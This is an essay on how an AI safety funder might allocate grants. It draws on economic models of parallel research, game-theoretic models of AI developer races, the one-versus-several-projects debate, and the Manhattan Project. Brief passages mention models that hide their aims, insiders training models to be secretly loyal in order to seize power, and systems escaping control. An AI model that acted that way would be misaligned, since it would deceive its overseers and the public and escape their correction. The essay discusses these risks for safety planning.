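A funder who can afford only one attempt at a time must decide which to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows that this is not always the approach with the highest average value. In its example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. Developing process alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7, yet the company should try omega first.

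The company should nevertheless start with omega. If omega succeeds, the search is over, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The gain is less than 1 per cent, so the example shows that the obvious order can be wrong, but not that choosing it loses much.

Weitzman's general rule gives each approach a "reservation price", the certain reward that would leave the sponsor indifferent between accepting it and paying to try the approach. Without interest, the reservation price z of an approach that costs c and yields an uncertain reward x satisfies

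c = the average of max(x − z, 0).

The sponsor tries the approach with the highest reservation price first and stops when her best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried approach. Rewards below an approach's reservation price do not affect the calculation of that price, because she can always discard a bad result. The rule therefore favours trying long shots with large payoffs early.

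If all the approaches aim at the same prize, the rule simplifies to trying next whichever has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose one approach has a 30 per cent chance and costs $30 million, and another has a 10 per cent chance and costs $5 million. Starting with the cheaper one costs an average of $32 million (5 + 0.9 × 30), while starting with the likelier one costs $33.5 million (30 + 0.7 × 5). The overall chance of success is 37 per cent in either order.

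If the company could develop only one process, it should choose alpha. Weitzman did not allow for parallel search, abandoning a project halfway, or approaches whose results are related. If results were related, he thought it plausible that the sponsor should start with the approach that would reveal most about the others, but he found no simple rule. If a safety funder is considering twenty grants that depend on one assumption about future models, it may do better to first fund an experiment that tests the assumption.

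### Why rivals choose similar projects

In the models so far, one sponsor chooses all the projects. Researchers usually choose their own, and Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argued that the projects researchers choose are too similar. In the paper's main model, two rival teams each pick a project. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. If one team moves away from its rival's approach, there is a greater chance that one will succeed when the other fails. Part of that benefit goes to the rival, so the team ignores that part when choosing its project.

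If two laboratories both work on a popular method that has a 50 per cent chance of working, it will either work for both or fail for both. They split the prize equally if it works, so each can expect a quarter of it. If one laboratory switched to an unusual method that costs the same and has an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one method works would rise from 50 per cent to 65. But the expected share of the laboratory that switched would fall from 25 per cent of the prize to 22.5, while its rival's would rise from 25 per cent to 42.5. Neither laboratory therefore has a reason to switch, although it would help everyone who needs a working method if one of them did.

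Dasgupta and Maskin also found that, in many cases, winner-takes-all rewards lead rivals to choose projects that are too risky. A team that is behind in quality benefits from gambling on an exceptional result, but some of that benefit comes at the expense of a team that would otherwise have won. Researchers competing for credit can therefore choose projects that are both too risky and too similar.

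Their model fixes the number of teams at two. In *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983), Pankaj Tandon examined the total amount of research and argued that competition can draw too much money into the same race. In a simple example, a prize is worth $100 million, both to society and to the winner. Any laboratory can compete by spending $10 million, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and those that succeed share the prize. A fourth laboratory would raise the chance of at least one success by only 6.25 percentage points, worth $6.25 million, which is less than the $10 million it would spend, so three is the best number. But laboratories will keep joining until there are nine, because each of the nine can still expect to win about $11.1 million for its $10 million.

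In AI safety, the winner rarely collects anything close to the value of the discovery, since most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Scherer noted that in such cases more parallel paths are worthwhile for society than private firms would find profitable. The field as a whole is therefore more likely to have too few attempts than too many, though a fashionable topic within it can still be overcrowded. A funder can correct this overcrowding by paying laboratories specifically to use the unusual method. In the example, a payment of just over 2.5 per cent of the prize would make the switch worthwhile for a laboratory. Making more grants and letting recipients pursue whichever method offers them the most credit may produce more copies of the popular method.

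### When shared results mislead everyone

Researchers who want only to find the best method can still abandon it too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment is already well understood, and further work on it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two test the new one.

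The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both experiments count slightly against it. Each result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance of two such results is 16 per cent. When the four researchers share their data, their probabilities that the new treatment is better all fall below one half, to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They stop testing it and never find the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run another experiment.

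Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 trials for each pattern of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on the better method faster when they found it, but they also settled on the worse one more often. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours were slower but more reliable. Among all possible networks of six people, density (the proportion of possible links that are present) predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape. A small gain in reliability sometimes took much more time.

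Later research has narrowed the result. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that continuing to pursue several approaches helps groups with hard problems but makes little difference for easy ones, which individuals tend to solve by themselves. Laboratory experiments with people have also found that limiting information sometimes improves a group's performance by encouraging its members to try different things. Those experiments used artificial search problems, and none shows how much communication would be best for a real research field.

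The problem in Zollman's example is that testing stopped, and a funder can prevent that directly by paying for it to continue. This doesn't require making researchers secretive, which would also slow the spread of good results. Exploring an unpromising approach takes a researcher's time and hurts her reputation, while the whole field benefits from what she finds, so researchers left to themselves will probably do too little of it. A funder could commit three years of support to a few unpopular approaches and agree beforehand not to withdraw it after one or two disappointing experiments. Otherwise, several grantmakers who read the same early results could all drop an approach together, much as the four researchers did.

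### Do the assumptions fit AI safety?

In Nelson's example, the air force could tell a good design from a poor one for $10 million. Some tests in safety research are as cheap. A team can try a tool for detecting deception on small models trained to deceive, and a funder could pay for many such pilots with the budget of one large programme.

However, parallel paths, like trial grants, quickly lose their value if the tests are misleading. If half of all poor fighter designs look good in test flights, building two prototypes costs $94 million and takes 54.4 months on average, compared with $90 million and 58 months for one. If delay costs $1 million a month, the totals are $148.4 million for two and $148 million for one, so the second prototype isn't worth building, and a third would increase the loss.

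Early tests of real weapons were often poor guides. Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) drew on about fifty case studies, most of them military. In ten of a dozen radar programmes, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, although the radars relied on familiar principles. Five of six fighters needed extensive airframe changes, and four ended up with engines other than those planned. Klein admitted that these were not a statistical sample. He concluded that a sponsor gains by postponing her choice only if she can reduce the uncertainty well before the project ends and at a reasonable cost. If she can learn the answer only by finishing the project, she has to choose on her initial estimates.

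Pilots on current models can reduce uncertainty early and cheaply, so a funder has good reason to fund many of them in parallel. But she should not assume that the approaches that do best will also work on more capable models.

A funder following the series strategy stops at the first success, so she must also be able to recognise one. Suppose that 20 per cent of safety methods work, and that 10 per cent of those that don't will pass every available test anyway. Of every 100 methods, 20 then pass because they work and 8 pass although they don't. A funder who stops at the first pass has a 29 per cent chance of relying on a method that will fail. If she continues until a second method passes, and developers can use both, the chance that neither works is about 8 per cent, provided their failures are unrelated. Nelson's air force had no use for a second fighter design, but a second safety method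 is valuable as a backup when developers combine protections, though two methods that passed the same inadequate test may well fail together.

*Selectionism and Learning* reaches a less favourable conclusion about running approaches side by side.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* used simulations to compare two strategies. Teams either pursued several approaches and picked the best at the end, or kept revising one approach as they learned. Revising one approach worked better when important influences were impossible to foresee and teams could not run trials in realistic conditions. This supports funding a long programme that can change its plan as new models appear, rather than a contest between fixed proposals. However, the simulations represent commercial projects, in which a team can survive and correct its mistakes.

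The harm from delay is harder to estimate for AI safety than for a fighter aircraft. If a dangerous model arrives in ten years, finishing a safeguard in year four instead of year six may gain little. If the model arrives in five years, a safeguard finished in year six could be useless. Average completion times don't capture this difference. With Nelson's figures, three parallel paths have a 78 per cent chance of finishing within 48 months, compared with 40 per cent for the three-design series strategy. Both are certain to finish within 120 months, and the series strategy is $10.4 million cheaper on average. A funder who thinks the two deadlines equally likely would have an 89 per cent chance of finishing in time with parallel paths and a 70 per cent chance with the series strategy. The extra $10.4 million is worth paying if she values those 19 percentage points more than anything else the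 money could buy.

In Nelson's example, a failed prototype costs the air force $10 million and does no other damage. Most failed safety research is similarly harmless, but experiments with dangerous capabilities may cause harm, and so does a faulty safeguard that leads a developer to release a model. Weitzman mentioned in a footnote that his formula can include the chance that a trial causes a catastrophic accident, which eliminates the rewards and ends the search.

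Suppose two approaches to a prize worth 100 each cost 1 to try. The first has a 20 per cent chance of success and the second 10 per cent. Their reservation prices are 95 and 90, so the first approach should be tried before the second. If the first also carries a 5 per cent risk of an accident that forfeits the prize, its reservation price drops to 75 and the safer approach should be tried first. The formula still understates the danger, because it includes only the lost prize and not harm to people outside the project.

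Running risky trials in parallel raises the chance of an accident. Three trials with independent 5 per cent risks have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one accident, whereas a funder who tries them in turn may succeed before reaching the third. Nelson's case for a second prototype does not apply to a second frontier developer, because one developer's success does not cancel the harm from another's accident.

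## Models of racing between AI developers

Since one developer's accident can harm everyone, the value of a grant to a developer depends on how its rivals respond. They may rush to keep up, or they may copy its precautions. A funder who looks only at the grant's effects inside the company may therefore not know whether it made the world safer.

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have built several models of racing between AI developers. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. These models are useful for showing how a change that sounds helpful, such as better information or a cheaper safeguard, might make rivals less careful. The numbers in them are assumptions, so the models can't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

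### Trading safety for the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

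Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 0.5, the least capable team with no precautions beats the most capable team with complete ones. When µ is 4, dropping every precaution makes up only a quarter of the gap between the least and most capable teams possible.

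The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth es to the team, so it gains εes/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

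s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster with n teams is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60 per cent for five.

### When another team makes the race more dangerous

Teams behave differently when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so abler teams take more care. If every team knows every capability, the ablest always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. With enmity of 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

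| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one of these comparisons. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. More rivals also make each team less careful, but this effect is the smaller one if capability matters enough. The benefit in the table is less than one percentage point, while the same three extra teams add 25 points of risk when µ is 2. The paper's advice was to encourage groups to merge, and to divide them only in very specific situations.

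In most later models, more developers mean more danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled developers that divide computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's stake. Each developer considers the danger to its own stake but not to its rivals'. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75 per cent figure, which came from a forecasting group's scenario, so the order of the figures is more informative than their exact values.

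Whether money makes developers safer may also depend on the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on precautions. Beyond a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Firms then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, according to a summary of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

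Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competing firms may release AI too early, but may also hold back too long, each hoping to free-ride on what a rival's experiments reveal. Premature releases were more likely when the firms' technologies were similar. The distance between competitors can matter as much as their number. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is capable enough to win by gambling, the race becomes safer when it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A funder who helps a second developer draw level could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

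### Lowering the safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Halving that loss would have the same effect as doubling µ. With five teams that know only their own capability, it would reduce the chance of disaster from 44 per cent to 4 per cent. This is a strong argument for funding research that lowers the safety tax and publishing the results. Funders can do this without guessing which developer will win.

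Safety improvements can also lead developers to take more risks. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity between two states is fairly low. If the most powerful version they can build has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the states can hold back until neither is ahead, then deploy a weaker, better-understood version. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version. Reducing that chance from 21 per cent to 16 can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. Further reductions lower the overall chance again.

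In Gan's model, too, developers offset part of the benefit of safety improvements. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and developers don't change speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 63 per cent. But they respond by doing more capabilities research, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Requiring all developers to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 per cent, even though they race harder.

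Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result about faster safety research. Two firms can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger until a firm goes beyond that level. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. The two firms can then sustain a safe pace if

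λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and racing forever is an equilibrium if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, both conditions hold, so the firms might race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If funders can raise g to 0.6, the second limit falls from 1 to 0.8 and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research works so well in this model partly because the firms always know where the safe level is and face no risk if they stay below it. Researchers cannot yet identify such a level for real AI systems. Until they can, it seems prudent to expect developers to use up some of the benefit of cheaper safeguards by moving faster.

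### Will rivals slow down too?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A funder might hope to avoid this difficulty by persuading one developer to pause first.

In Gan's calculation, one of three developers cuts its capability research from 50 per cent of its computing power to almost nothing. The other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57. If a rule made all three cut back equally, the chance would fall to 6 per cent, so one developer's near-total cut achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would. Rivals might not slow down at all in response to a smaller cut, and could even speed up if the prize for winning were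 less valuable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and predict that competitors would slow down if a developer could make a binding commitment to caution.

Fudenberg and Koh show how a firm's decision to race can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one of their examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to make racing the better choice against such a rival. If the rival were willing to slow down too, both firms would do better by holding back.

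Such cooperation requires each firm to see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, finds that if each firm learns too slowly of the other's decision to stop, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, though with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait to see the other stop first.

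By contrast, information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another, so they learn only how close the race is. A funder who pays for ways to verify that developers are keeping an agreement therefore gives them more useful information than one who publishes rankings of their models. A leading developer might also persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing discoveries with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the laggard promises in return not to develop the dangerous technology, but when the prize is large, such pacts are possible only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

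Warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be may influence developers less than funders expect. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the disaster can have no effect on a developer's decision, since it harms winner and loser alike. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, the developer faces the same danger whether it waits or not. The reasoning fails if waiting lowers the total danger, for instance by giving both developers time to finish a safeguard.

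There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices increased a player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, or that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Exploratory analysis suggested that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were falling behind, and that the odds of doing so nearly doubled after their opponent had chosen it. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the game left out the shared danger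 that makes AI races unusual. The results still give some reason to worry about strengthening one developer until others feel they are losing.

### The race to the top

Supporters of a careful developer hope for a "race to the top", in which others follow its example and companies compete to be safe as well as fast. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list three ways competition could encourage this. Developers may look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

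The strongest argument for concentrating on one frontier effort is that only one developer has to succeed. If that developer finds a safeguard that works and builds it into a popular product, its rivals can no longer tell regulators that the safeguard is too expensive. The developer might also produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead models to deceive their makers, which would alarm staff at every other developer. A researcher outside the industry could make either discovery, but might find it harder to prove that the safeguard is practical in a large commercial system.

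Critics reply that customers notice when a model makes mistakes but cannot tell when it is hiding its aims. Only a few experts could check a developer's claim to have solved that problem, and the developer might keep a valuable method secret. The race to the top is therefore most plausible for precautions that also improve the product. If a precaution delays a release by six months, rivals have a good reason not to copy it because the safety tax is high. A careful developer also has to keep up with the frontier for others to follow its example, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so may not serve even the racer's own interests.

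Recent events fit both views. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. This could be a race to the top. But the accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. The companies agreed to the precautions that set them back least in the race. The President also signed the accord, so it is hard to tell how much any company's example contributed to it.

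### Adding up the risks for a funder

A funder can put these effects together in a short calculation. She lists the developers, estimates the chance that each will be the one in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and estimates the chance of catastrophe if it is. Total risk is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where p is a developer's chance of leading and r is the risk if it does.

Suppose a relatively safe developer has a 0.3 chance of leading and would pose a risk of 0.10 if it led, while any other leader would pose a risk of 0.20. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.17. A grant that raises the safer developer's chance of leading to 0.4 lowers the total to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.16. But if the grant also intensifies the race and makes every developer 0.01 riskier, the total returns to 0.4 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 0.17. If instead the safer developer's example makes the others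 0.01 safer, the total falls to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.154.

The benefit of changing the leader is the shift in the chance of leading times the difference in risk, here 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both numbers are probably too high. The donor with $1 billion would add so little to Anthropic's funds that she might shift its chance of leading by only a tenth of a percentage point. That would lower total risk by 0.0001, and an increase of the same size in everyone's risk would cancel it. She may also have the two risk figures the wrong way round. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that, the expected benefit of the original grant drops from 0.01 to 0.004.

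The funder can use the same calculation to compare other grants. Cutting the safer developer's own risk from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers the original total by 0.006. Cutting the other developers' risk from 0.20 to 0.18 lowers it by 0.014, because they are more likely to lead. Research that cuts every developer's risk by 0.01 lowers the total as much as raising the safer developer's chance of leading by ten percentage points, and she can fund it without knowing which developer is safer.

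The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Exactly one developer leads, and only the leader can cause a catastrophe.
- A developer is equally risky whether it leads narrowly or by two years.
- The safer developer gains its extra chance of leading from rivals of average risk. If it gained only from a rival with a risk of 0.12, the benefit would be a fifth as large.
- The date doesn't matter, although a catastrophe is easier to prevent if researchers have had longer to prepare.
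- All catastrophes count equally, and nothing else about the winner matters.

The first assumption makes the largest difference. If one developer with a risk of 0.10 and two with a risk of 0.20 each all build dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 42 per cent. Changing the order in which they finish does not lower this chance unless the first uses its lead to protect people from the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If so, a funder should care much less about who is ahead.

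### One Western project or several

If extra developers add so much risk, it might be better to have only one. Some proposals would merge the leading Western developers, nearly all of which are American, or close all but one. Governments would have to do this, but safety funders pay for much of the research and advocacy that might inform the decision. Hadshar and Davidson compared having one project with having several on four points.

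A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. The benefit would probably be smaller than this suggests, because teams inside the project might still compete and good regulation could restrain several developers without merging them.

Merging American AI developers into one project would pool their computing power, which might give the United States a longer lead over China and therefore more time to pause when AI first becomes dangerous. But a large project could be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own developers. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to stop and test.

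A single project would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the government. A few insiders might train its models to be secretly loyal to them and use those models to seize control of the country, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover the secret loyalty. Competition constrains rival companies whether they like it or not, but the people in charge of a single project could later abandon any checks and balances its founders wrote into its rules.

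Fourth, a single project could either help or harm information security. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stressed that they were very unsure, and thought that how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and acknowledged that someone more worried about it might reasonably prefer a single project.

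The main reply is that more projects create more chances for something to go wrong. Each project that builds a very capable system might build one that escapes control, even if nobody is racing. If the chance is 10 per cent each time and the failures are independent, one project has a 10 per cent risk and five have a 41 per cent risk. Defenders of several projects answer that one success might protect everyone. If each has a 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable safety method and will share it, five projects have a 92 per cent chance that at least one finds it. The first calculation applies if a single dangerous system can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it, which seems more plausible for systems much more capable than people. The second applies if a safe system arrives in time and other developers adopt its methods, by choice or because governments make them, which seems more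 plausible for today's models.

Critics also say that regulation strong enough to stop several developers from racing would be a form of centralisation. But a regulator with the power to approve or block each large training run does not own the resulting systems, and companies can take it to court.

Backing one of several developers is a poor substitute for a single project, because the rivals remain and the race continues. If the funder's favourite pulls far ahead, it may gain the kind of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson, without the public checks that a government could impose. They recommend work that would be useful with either one project or several, such as better protection against theft and methods for detecting secret loyalties in AI systems. A safety funder can pay for both before governments decide how many projects there should be.

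## The Manhattan Project

People who want a single large AI effort often point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was one organisation under one commander, General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942 and had two kinds of bomb ready less than three years later. Within that organisation, though, Groves and his advisers funded several competing technical approaches at once.

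### Two materials and two designs

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons that split further atoms. The reaction becomes an explosion only if enough of the right material comes together very quickly, so the project needed both a suitable material and a way to bring it together fast enough.

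One possible material was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. The two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass, so engineers had to enrich the uranium (raise its share of uranium-235) by physical means. They considered four:

- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
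- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross more readily.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards.
- Thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter form collects near the hot wall and rises.

The other material was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, so this route avoided enrichment. But in mid-1942 nobody had run a reactor or produced a visible quantity of plutonium.

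The project also had two main bomb designs. A gun bomb fires one piece of material into another, and it relied on familiar artillery. An implosion bomb uses surrounding explosives to crush a core inwards, which had to happen almost perfectly symmetrically, and nobody had achieved that.

### Why Conant kept every method

In May 1942, James Conant, the president of Harvard and the project's chief scientific adviser, had to recommend which production methods to fund. He wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make some of them six months or a year slower than others. Dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Conant's committee recommended planning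 full production by all of them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, counts four methods rather than five, probably because it treats two kinds of reactor as one.

Expert opinion about the best method changed often enough to justify his caution. In 1940 many scientists favoured the centrifuge. In July 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other three enrichment methods, along with plutonium. In the autumn of 1942 the project's executive committee considered putting all its money into electromagnetic separation, but Conant talked its members out of it. Within weeks, a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant.

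Conant also had less scientific reasons for diversifying. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* reports that he feared Germany might be as much as a year ahead and that a three-month delay could be fatal. He also told Bush that scientists whose methods lost out might complain publicly. Some of the project's diversification therefore helped keep the peace among researchers. Safety funders in a divided field face the same temptation to placate researchers, and a portfolio built that way may reflect each faction's influence more than the promise of its ideas.

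The project's leaders dropped methods when tests went badly. In November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking the trial machines and production would have needed tens of thousands of centrifuges. They built full-size plants for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium, largely skipping the usual pilot stage. Groves's rule was to build both if one method was good and another promising, because time mattered more than money.

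Groves was committing that money with very little information. When he asked scientists in October 1942 how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb, they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944, no production method was working well. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the magnets of the first electromagnetic unit. The second unit had made only about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent by the end of February. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no satisfactory barrier, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State were unfinished.

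Then plutonium proved unsuitable for the gun design. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had put most of its effort into a plutonium gun, because a uranium version would need only minor changes. Its first plutonium samples came from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In April 1944 it received samples made in a reactor, whose atoms split spontaneously about five times as often. The neutrons this released would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. On 17 July the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun. Pilot tests of AI safety methods on small models can mislead in the same way.

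The project now had a design for a uranium bomb but too little enriched uranium to build it, and it had no working design for a plutonium bomb. Its best hope for using the plutonium was implosion, which a small group had been studying as a backup. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that faster, more symmetrical implosions would need less plutonium and less purification. In July 1944 Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. He told Groves that, for the next month, the laboratory should still be able to restart the abandoned plutonium work with no more than a month's delay.

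Implosion was still unlikely to succeed. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) found that the experimenters lacked theoretical knowledge, adequate instruments and an established organisation for the work. Teams studied each problem in several overlapping ways, so the laboratory diversified again within its chosen approach.

For uranium, Groves turned to thermal diffusion, which the government's advisers had set aside in 1940 and again in 1942. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy, which was interested in nuclear power for submarines. At Oppenheimer's suggestion, Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running.

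Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but even slight enrichment helped the electromagnetic separators. Each separator could process a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed roughly doubled the uranium-235 it collected. By April 1945 the project was ready to pass uranium through the thermal plant, then the gaseous diffusion plant and finally the electromagnetic plant.

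On 16 July 1945 the project successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. American aircraft dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### What each path cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending through 1945, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the project's work.

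| Path or activity | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% | Final enrichment of uranium for the gun bomb |
| Thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 0.8% | Slight enrichment before the other stages |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% | Plutonium for the implosion bombs |
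| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% | Backup material for reactors |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | Design of both bombs |
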